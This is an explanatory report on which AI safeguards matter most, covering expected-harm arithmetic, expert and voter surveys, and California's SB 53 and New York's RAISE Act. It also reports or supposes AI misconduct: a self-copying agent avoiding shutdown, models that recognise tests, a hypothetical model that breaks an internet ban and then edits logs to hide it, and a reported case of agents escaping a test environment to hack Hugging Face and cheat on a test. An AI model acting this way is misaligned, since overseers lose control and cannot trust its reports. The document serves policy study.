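# Which AI Guardrails Matter Most for Keeping Society Safe, and How They Compare

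## What a guardrail is and how to judge its importance

An AI guardrail, or safeguard, is any rule, institution or technical measure meant to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from giving bomb-making instructions, a law that makes companies report accidents, and a DNA supplier's practice of checking what its customers order. Most of the current debate concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and power chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable models.

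At first these companies mostly set their own rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by over 100 experts, describes how that began to change. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, written rules for testing their models and for what to do when a test shows danger. The European Union's AI Act came into force the same year, and South Korea and California have since passed laws.

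Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 distinct proposed measures from 13 documents. Testing and auditing accounted for 127 of them, and training models to follow human values and intentions accounted for nine. These counts show how often the documents mention a type of measure, not how important it is. The paper did not assess how well any of the measures works, what it costs or how it interacts with the others.

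### Where a guardrail acts

People sort safeguards by who carries them out, by the risk they address, or by whether they change a machine or human behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), an agenda for technical safety research, uses three headings: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Sorting safeguards by when they act has a practical advantage over these methods because it shows what must already have gone wrong before a safeguard matters.

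The earliest guardrails apply before training. A developer can leave dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the data from which a model learns. A government can restrict compute, the amount of calculation that training requires, or require developers to get permission first. Filtering the data looks promising. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times more effective than defences added after training at resisting later attempts to retrain a model for harm. But the datasets are enormous and multilingual, filters make errors, and filtering can remove useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind.

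Other safeguards work inside the model. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, mainly by rewarding answers that human raters like. Raters' preferences are an imperfect guide to safety, and users can sometimes get around a refusal by rephrasing the request or breaking it into harmless-looking steps.

At release, the developer tests the finished model for dangerous abilities and decides who gets it. The decision with the longest-lasting consequences is whether to make the model open-weight, which lets anyone download, run and alter its trained parameters. A company can change or switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

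Once people are using a model, the company that runs it can filter inputs and outputs, watch accounts for signs of crime, check users' identities, or require a human to approve an agent's actions. These measures all depend on the company running the model, so someone who runs a downloaded copy at home can leave the filters off.

After harm has happened, authorities can learn what went wrong from incident reports, and victims can get compensation through liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Neither undoes the damage, but both can help prevent later incidents, and a company that expects to pay for harm may take more care beforehand.

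The last group of guardrails is outside the AI industry. Hospitals keep offline backups, banks add a second step to logins, and DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures help whichever model an attacker uses, including one unknown to regulators. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against harm from AI in particular.

A law can operate at any of these points. The scheme classifies a safeguard by where it interrupts the harm, regardless of who ordered it.

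### The harms at stake

Misuse is harm by a person who uses AI as a tool, as when a criminal has a model write malicious software. In an accident nobody intends harm and the system simply fails, for instance by giving a patient unsafe medical advice. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it. An agent that copied itself to outside computers to avoid being shut down would be a case. (Some writers reserve the phrase for something graver, a system outside anyone's control with no clear way of getting it back.)

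Categories of AI risk can overlap. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The survey had one category for people using AI as a weapon and another for dangerous capabilities in the AI itself, which could cause harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

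Other social harms build slowly, with no single moment of failure. AI may concentrate wealth and power in the hands of whoever owns the best systems. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from this by 2030 at 18% if governments and companies carried on as they were, close to the 21% they gave to weapons and cyberattacks. They counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Those thresholds are very unequal, and the percentages are averages of personal belief, so they are more useful for comparing risks than as forecasts. It is hard to say what a content filter would do about this risk, because a model can obey every instruction safely while its owner accumulates power.

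### Six criteria

Arguments over which safeguard matters more tend to turn on six questions.

A guardrail's importance depends partly on how much harm it would prevent if it worked as designed. A measure that stops a pandemic matters more than one that stops spam, however well engineered the spam filter is.

What share of developers and systems does it reach? A rule written for frontier developers may leave out everyone who modifies an open-weight model.

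A guardrail's importance depends partly on whether the people it covers obey it and whether anyone checks. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. As of early 2026, there was no standard outside audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

Whether a guardrail should act before or after harm depends on the kind of harm. For damage that is frequent and spreads fast, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) prioritizes quick response and containment. For damage that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests before deployment, danger thresholds set in advance, and a working way to shut the system down.

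Judging a guardrail includes weighing its drawbacks, financial and otherwise. Filters use extra compute, and strict policing of accounts can lock out researchers who test models for flaws. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

Guardrails also differ in how easily they can be undone if they prove mistaken. A government can repeal a reporting duty and lose little beyond the effort spent on paperwork, but a licensing system that drives small firms out of the market may still have effects after the law is repealed.

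### Putting numbers on it

Effectiveness, reach and obedience fit into one formula:

**expected harm avoided = probability of harm × size of harm × (effectiveness × coverage × compliance)**

The first two terms make up the usual definition of risk. Effectiveness is the share of harm that the safeguard removes where people apply it fully. Coverage is the share of developers it reaches, and compliance is the share of those developers who follow it.

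The terms in brackets multiply, so modest losses in each one reduce the product more than intuition suggests. *Effective Coverage in Health Systems* (Karim and de Savigny, 2023) traces this idea in public health to a 1978 paper by T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization and to Peter Tugwell's group in Canada, which expressed it as a chain of probabilities in 1985. A treatment must reach the patient, the clinic must give it correctly, and the patient must take it. Because losses at each step compound, treatments that work more than 80% of the time in trials often benefit fewer than 20% of the people who need them. *Coverage and Awareness of and Compliance with Mass Drug Administration* reports that in one campaign against lymphatic filariasis, a parasitic disease, in the Burdwan district of West Bengal, distributors got the drug to 48.76% of the population, but only 34.16% of the population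 swallowed it.

Two hypothetical AI safeguards target the same harm. The strict one is 90% effective but reaches 40% of developers, while the mild one is 30% effective and reaches all of them.

| Safeguard | Effectiveness | Coverage | Compliance | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, everyone covered obeys | 90% | 40% | 100% | 36% |
| Mild, everyone covered obeys | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
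| Strict, four in five obey | 90% | 40% | 80% | 28.8% |

With perfect obedience the strict safeguard wins. If only 80% of those it covers comply, it falls behind the mild one and the order reverses. The tipping point is about 83%. (If obedience to the mild rule also slipped to 80%, it would remove 24% and the strict rule would lead again, so the comparison depends on which rule people are more tempted to break.)

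To turn shares into money, suppose there is a 10% chance of a $100 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 billion, of which the strict safeguard saves $3.6 billion at full compliance and the mild one $3 billion. Readers who reject the 10% can use another number without changing the ranking, since both safeguards face the same probability and the same loss. This is the formula's most useful property, but it doesn't hold when the two safeguards address different harms. Ranking them then requires an estimate of, for example, how likely a pandemic is compared with a collapse of democratic government.

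The example also treats all developers as equally dangerous, so its coverage term can understate the harm a rule prevents. If the 40% of developers covered by the strict rule build the models behind 80% of the danger, the rule removes 72% of the harm at full compliance. Coverage can also overstate the harm prevented. Health workers in West Bengal needed lasting coverage of 85% or more to stop transmission of the disease, and some AI harms probably have a similar threshold. If a single open-weight release would give everyone a dangerous ability, a rule that binds 95% of developers may prevent much less than 95% of the harm.

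Saeri and colleagues also asked their expert panel to suppose that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against AI risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 18% to 11% for concentrated power. Those are cuts of roughly two fifths, though they are only approximate because the experts may have had quite different packages of measures in mind. Still, anyone who claims a 36% cut from one safeguard is claiming nearly as much as this panel expected from all these efforts combined.

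### The evidence dilemma

Most of the numbers the formula needs do not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve from month to month, but evidence about their effects takes longer to gather, and major laws usually take years to pass. A government that acts early may lock in a bad rule, while one that waits for proof may leave society exposed to harm it could have prevented.

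Writing rules early and waiting for more evidence both carry risks. Several early rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, on the theory that bigger training runs produce more dangerous models. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by letting it use more compute while it answers, which such a threshold does not count. Waiting does not guarantee better evidence, though. Developers keep much of the evidence to themselves, and tests before release are poor predictors of how models behave in the world, partly because models have become better at recognising when they are being tested.

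Some people think AI regulation should wait for more evidence. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he called for rules grounded in empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants to keep existing law until researchers understand what risk AI adds to that of ordinary computing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that regulates nothing until it has evidence may never get it, and points out that the tobacco industry asked for more research for years. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

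Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers do their work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts, and include duties to register models, document risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues concede that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

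This argument seems right. The burden of paperwork is probably small next to the harms in question, though Casper and colleagues mostly assert this rather than measure it. But the argument does not resolve the dilemma for the most disputed measures, such as bans and prior approval (a rule that nobody may train or release a model until an authority permits it). For those, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends adaptive governance, which means acting on the best evidence available, stating the uncertainties openly, watching what happens and revising.

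Revision works only if the first mistake is survivable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that policy cannot rest on probability estimates alone when harm might be irreversible and nobody can give a defensible probability for it. A low estimate in such a case is a reason to keep monitoring, but it does not put an upper limit on the danger. Revision also requires someone to collect the results. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries in August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

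## Which safeguards experts and the public put first

Nobody has measured how much harm most AI safeguards prevent, so researchers have asked people for their opinions. Some asked what AI companies should do, some asked which measures would work, and others asked what governments will probably manage to do. A safeguard can rate highly on one of these questions and poorly on another.

### What AI companies ought to do

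In spring 2023, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and six co-authors sent a survey to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and non-profit groups, and 51 responded. Their paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), reports how strongly the experts agreed with 50 statements about what companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental tasks. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and half of them finished within 11 minutes.

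On average, 85.2% of the 51 respondents supported a statement and 4.6% opposed it. Seven practices tied for first place with 98% support, meaning all but about one person agreed: assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, bringing in outside auditors, restricting how people may use a model, monitoring its use, red teaming (hiring people to attack the model to find flaws), and checking research for possible harms before publishing it.

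Among the least popular ideas were telling rival companies before releasing a powerful model (an average of 0.4), not releasing models far more capable than any existing one (0.6), letting companies scrutinise each other (0.7) and telling a government before release (0.9). Three of these would give a competitor or a government advance notice of a release or access to a company's work, and the fourth would hold back a product. Academics rated telling a government higher than company staff did (1.5 against 0.5), but with only 13 academics and 25 company respondents, that gap could be due to chance.

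Across the whole list, though, company staff agreed most strongly, averaging 1.54 against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Perhaps people closer to the technology worry more about it, or perhaps company staff agreed more because Schuett and his co-authors took many of the statements from what companies already did or had said they would do.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, later had two evaluators examine the survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both rated it highly, though one evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest. In *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, one evaluator asked whether the sample leaned towards people who already cared about AGI safety, and thought the answers showed agreement in principle, without the trade-offs that a real rule involves. The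 other objected that companies were being credited for agreeing with their own practices.

The researchers had conceded much of this. They chose experts they knew of, and they suspected that abstract wording had pushed agreement up. They called this "a feature, not a bug", since broad support gives regulators something to build on. That is reasonable, but it's still unclear what the respondents supported. An outside audit could mean a week of supervised access, or months of inspection with the right to publish the results, and someone might favour one and oppose the other. Almost every safeguard on the list also scored well, so a government with one bill to pass cannot use the results to decide what to put in it.

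### A ranking that takes obedience for granted

In November 2024, another group of researchers got closer to a ranking. Of the 303 experts they invited, 76 took part, judging 27 measures against four kinds of large-scale risk. Their fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Separating the risks was an improvement because a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons may do nothing about a biased hiring system.

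Three measures stood out. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of the experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would help, 70% to 86% said the same of a risk assessment before release, and 62% to 87% of an outside audit before release. These ranges overlap too much to rank the three measures with any confidence.

Each expert also chose a combination of ten measures from the list of 27. This is a harder test than rating measures one at a time, because the expert has to leave 17 out. It also accounts for overlap between measures. For example, an expert may think that a company's own risk assessment and an outside audit both work, but see little point in having both. The order changed, but the same three measures remained the favourites.

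A high score in this kind of survey means that many people think a measure helps, though they may not think it helps much. Suppose 90% of experts believe that measure A cuts a risk by 5%, half believe that measure B cuts the same risk by 40%, and the rest in each case think the measure is useless. A gets more support, but the average expert expects a cut of 4.5% from A and 20% from B. Ranking safeguards by agreement will therefore put a safeguard that half the field considers hopeless low on the list, even if it would transform AI safety.

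The most serious limit is that the researchers told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well, and competent authorities oversaw it. In the formula for expected harm avoided, this sets compliance at or near 100% for every measure. The researchers had a good reason for this instruction, since each expert would otherwise have imagined a different amount of cheating. But the resulting ranking doesn't account for the difficulty of getting safeguards required, properly carried out and overseen, which is the hardest part.

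This probably overstates the value of some measures more than others. An incident report depends on a company telling the authorities about its own failure, and the worse the failure, the stronger the temptation to keep quiet. An audit before release is harder to skip unnoticed, because the auditor's signature would be missing, though a company can still choose a lenient auditor. If the experts had ranked the measures as companies would really carry them out, audits might well have ranked above incident reports, or both might have ranked below a cruder measure that is easier to check.

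Six people, or 7.9% of the sample, came from industry. They have an interest in playing down rules that would bind their employers, but they are also the most likely to know what a measure would cost and how a company could comply on paper without changing anything.

### Who should draw the line

Schuett later led a narrower survey about thresholds for AI systems. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 and got answers from 166, though not everyone answered every question. They define a threshold as a point set in advance beyond which extra precautions become necessary. It can be based on the compute used in training, the model's capabilities, or an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be.

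Of 98 statements, the most popular was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold, which averaged 1.56 on the same scale from −2 to 2. The second was that conflicts of interest can affect how people set thresholds (1.54). The least popular was that AI companies should set thresholds alone (−1.43). The experts also opposed governments setting them alone (−0.42) and preferred panels of companies, governments, academics and affected people (1.08). They favoured accredited third parties (1.28) over state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79) to check whether models have crossed thresholds.

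The experts largely agreed on who should do the checking, but much less on when a bad result should stop a release. They agreed that a company should pause development and deployment if a model crosses a "red line", an ability so dangerous that no precaution makes it acceptable (1.27). Support was lower (0.83) for a pause when precautions might in principle be enough but the company cannot put them in place. Schuett and colleagues also asked about a strict rule against releasing a model whose estimated risk is too high. The average response was 0.00, mainly because respondents did not trust current methods of estimating risk.

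Respondents disagreed most about compute thresholds. Those from the private sector leaned slightly against using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned clearly in favour (0.79). The gap was similar on whether a company should notify an independent public body when its model crosses a capability threshold, with private-sector respondents averaging 0.5 and everyone else 1.33. These respondents came from the private sector in general, so they are not directly comparable with the enthusiastic company staff of 2023. Still, industry seems to support good practice inside a company more than duties to outsiders. A larger industry share in the November 2024 survey would probably have lowered some of its scores.

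Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their design was partly leading. They never asked participants whether thresholds were a good idea, and presenting 98 statements about the details may have implied that they were.

Outside checking ranked at or near the top in all three surveys. This agreement is some evidence that the result is reliable, since the questions and samples differed. It is weaker evidence than three independent surveys would provide, because the same researcher led two of these surveys and few people specialise in this subject.

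### How much danger would remain

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gives a rough idea of how safe a country would be if its government adopted every favourite on these lists, based on experts' guesses about the risks themselves. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

The experts estimated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments added no new measures. With pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, none of the 24 fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table below, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

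| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | about 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | about 39% |
| AI that pursues unintended goals | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive racing | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |

Competitive racing, in which companies or states rush out unsafe systems to get ahead of each other, shows the biggest proportional drop. Saeri and colleagues caution that a large drop need not mean a risk is easy to reduce, so this result alone does not show that governments should start there. The experts may have thought that measures were already on the way, or a risk that starts high may have further to fall. The second explanation does not fit racing, which started below weapons and cyberattacks and ended further below them. But the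 uncertainty is large, with 95% intervals without new measures of 12.0% to 21.6% for racing and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks.

Environmental harm, unemployment and concentrated power come largely from how the economy works. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards inside a model cannot fix problems of market structure, and they point to competition policy and labour protections instead. Popular safeguards such as audits and incident reports therefore suit only some of the harms that worry this panel.

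On a five-point scale of responsibility, the panel gave developers of general-purpose models median scores of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, and did the same for governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public who live with the consequences scored 2 to 3 for responsibility and 4 to 5 for vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues see a problem with this division, because a developer that slows down for safety bears the whole burden while everybody shares the benefit. The people best placed to prevent harm therefore have reasons not to. Developers under such pressure may also lobby for weaker rules, and then both of the groups that the panel relied on would fail.

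Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures work, and they list other reasons for caution. Specialists in a subject often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced far lower estimates of catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, though one of them counted only events that killed around 800 million people, while this study's threshold was one million. The drop in estimated risk between the two scenarios is probably more reliable than either estimate, since a pessimistic expert would give high odds in both.

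### What experts want and what they expect

Experts also doubt that governments will follow their recommendations. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) consulted 29 specialists in European AI policy over two rounds in 2024. They asked separately how desirable and how likely each of several possible developments was.

Respondents often wanted one outcome but expected another, which Ojanen and colleagues call a "desirability-probability gap". Of the respondents, 86% wanted strong international institutions for governing AI by 2030, but 28% thought them likely. Nearly half wanted severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years, but 82% called such restrictions unlikely or gave a neutral answer. And 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next decade, leaving gaps in the rules.

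In the second round, they asked what would keep the EU's AI Act useful as the technology changes. Enough money and staff for enforcement ranked first, and 12 of the 18 respondents called it very important. Legal design features that the EU has promoted ranked lower. Regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under supervision before the full rules apply, came last. In another question, 80% rejected continuing to rely on industry to regulate itself.

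The panel thus put enforcement first, whereas respondents in November 2024 had to assume that enforcement would be competent. The two findings are consistent, because audits and incident reports look excellent to experts who assume competent enforcement, but without that assumption enforcement becomes the first priority. A government that relied only on the earlier ranking might require audits without hiring anyone to review them.

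The panel was very small, with two people from industry in the first round and one in the second. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the panel more confident in formal regulation than a balanced group would be. They think the result on enforcement is more reliable, because companies also want to know how officials will apply the law.

Respondents to a later, larger survey were even more pessimistic about governments. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, collected between April and June 2026. More than 80% expected the world's AI rules in 2035 to be more fragmented than coherent, and only 5% believed that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. Over 70% thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would bring countries'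 rules closer together, while 9% expected an accident to make little difference.

*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, a companion article by the same authors, reports that respondents see an accident as "the most likely trigger for change". The full results support a weaker claim. Respondents said what an accident would do if it happened, and many said much the same about a treaty, but they did not say they expected an accident to come first.

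The CFR sample is also useful for judging whether the United States and China will sign an agreement, but much less so for judging whether an audit would catch a dangerous model. The organisers recruited CFR members and people from partner institutes abroad, and 84% of those who gave a location were based in North America. Of the respondents who described their own expertise, 73% claimed good or deep knowledge of international relations, and 39% claimed the same for AI.

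Opinions of this kind can go out of date within months. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research group, recently surveyed people who work in national security. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, says many respondents had to update their predictions within a few months. After the survey closed, there were incidents in which frontier models escaped control, and Tkeshelashvili is sure these would have affected the answers. By that standard the 2023 survey is very old, and even the Delphi panel, which gave its final ratings in November 2025, was judging an earlier generation of models.

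### What voters choose

Voters' opinions are a poor guide to whether a safeguard works, but they affect whether a law can pass and last. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. Most of the policy questions made people choose between two approaches.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
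| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The first three rows show that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban that would last until research proved more powerful systems safe. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% did. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules to 38% when it was data centres with safeguards.

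The wording also favored the mandatory standards. The institute presented them as a way to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, and presented the option of no regulation as leaving users responsible for anything illegal. When it asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models to the headline figure of 78% for those standards. Majority support for oversight is therefore fairly secure, but its size depends on the question.

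The AI Policy Institute designed the questionnaire, and its report seems to argue for regulation. For instance, it interprets the vote for a ban over no rules as a rejection of having no rules more than a call for a ban. That may be right, but nobody asked the voters why they chose it. The respondents had signed up to online panels. Weighting can correct for their age, education or past vote, but it cannot fully correct for whatever makes someone join a panel. The institute replies that in 2023 it paid YouGov, an established polling company, to repeat some of its questions, and that the results were close. This gives some reassurance about the panel but not about the wording of the questions, which YouGov left unchanged.

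Brandt and Segal cite another survey, from March 2026, in which 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. This supports the same conclusion, but it measures general support for regulation and doesn't show which safeguard people would put first.

Party made little difference in the June poll, where 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans supported mandatory standards. This suggests that such a law might survive a change of government. Age mattered more, as only 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. The least popular proposal, supported by 16%, was to stop individual states from regulating AI.

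In the poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, the highest figure for any question, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. These figures are hard to interpret because neither question offered a rival policy or mentioned a drawback, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nothing competes with it. The 82% support looks less firm next to the 21% who chose a temporary ban over standards, although a voter could consistently prefer standards to a ban and still agree with the statement if today's systems are well short of human intelligence.

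The off-switch question did not define the switch. The institute's report mentions possibilities including controls on the chips that run a model, a company's power to withdraw access to it, and cutting the electricity to a data centre. Different people would decide whether to use each one.

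## Disclosure and incident reporting under California's SB 53

Experts in the November 2024 survey rated incident reporting about as highly as any safeguard listed, assuming companies would do it properly. California was the first US state to require frontier developers to report incidents. Governor Newsom vetoed the tougher SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026.

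The approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Newsom's request after the veto. They wanted the state to "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state lets companies choose their precautions, because they understand their own models better than officials do, but makes them publish those choices and checks whether they are telling the truth. So far, SB 53 relies much more on companies' disclosures than on checks of their accuracy.

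### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to large frontier developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must publish some basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects the model's parameters from theft, and how it handles models that only its own staff use. These requirements concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage,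 in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for managing these risks and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage them. A company with weak precautions therefore complies if it describes them honestly.

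A large developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. About every three months, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that this makes the office, which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, an important overseer of frontier AI.

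The same office receives incident reports. Four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

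The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public will not see these reports. According to CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, they are exempt from records requests, and even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may be partly redacted.

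The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own safety framework. For a company that only just qualifies as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### New York's version

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* began as a rather different bill from SB 53, but late amendments brought it close. The two laws now share the same compute and revenue thresholds and define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words. For the remaining differences, this section relies on the act itself, the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

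| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No |
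| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years |

In New York, the reporting deadline runs from when a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't wait to finish its own inquiry before reporting. The state also charges large developers for the cost of running the new office. This funding may matter more than the deadline, because the European specialists whom Ojanen and colleagues consulted ranked money and staff for enforcement above everything else.

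New York's text requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but oddly, its fines apply only to large ones. A small company with a very capable model could hide an incident and owe no fine under that clause.

### One incident under both laws

Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to maintain its own software, and a safety rule forbids the model from connecting to the internet. One night the model finds a badly configured server, uses it to get online, downloads a tool it needs and finishes the job. An engineer notices the next morning. Nobody is hurt and nothing is stolen.

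Neither state would get a report, because nobody tampered with the model's parameters, no catastrophe occurred, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The clause on deception does not apply either, because the model broke the rule openly.

Now suppose the model also edited the server's logs to hide what it had done. This is deception aimed at the company's monitoring during ordinary work, so whether the company has to report it depends on whether the episode shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgement first. If it decides the episode does, it has 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York; otherwise, it notifies neither state. The episode might still appear in the regular summary of internal risks, but that summary covers the company's assessments and need not list everything that went wrong.

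New York's shorter deadline therefore matters in a case like this only if the company first decides that the case counts as a reportable incident. Both definitions mostly cover events in which someone has already been hurt.

California has already had a real case much more serious than the invented one. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Yet the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

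That reading fits the text, since there were no known injuries and no sign of a billion dollars in damage. Only the deception clause is open to dispute, because the agents operated for days before OpenAI knew, but escaping someone's notice is not the same as deceiving them. OpenAI did disclose the attack publicly, but not because of SB 53.

### The first year

Nobody outside the state government knows how many incident reports California received in 2026. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in January 2027. New York's equivalent duty starts in 2028. A low total would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few incidents occurred, that companies read the definition of an incident narrowly, or that they failed to notice incidents.

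*Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), is the fullest study of the law so far. It presents SB 53 mainly as a way out of the evidence dilemma, since the law obliges companies to produce information that later laws can use. It also argues that California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Basic questions remained open in November 2026, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort the reports they receive.

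Their study is more a guide to carrying out the law than a measurement of its effects, and some contributors have ties to the law or to AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, co-led the expert report behind SB 53 and now works at Anthropic, and an adviser has since joined OpenAI. But harsher critics share their concern about checking compliance. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), written to oppose replacing state laws with a national copy of SB 53, Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

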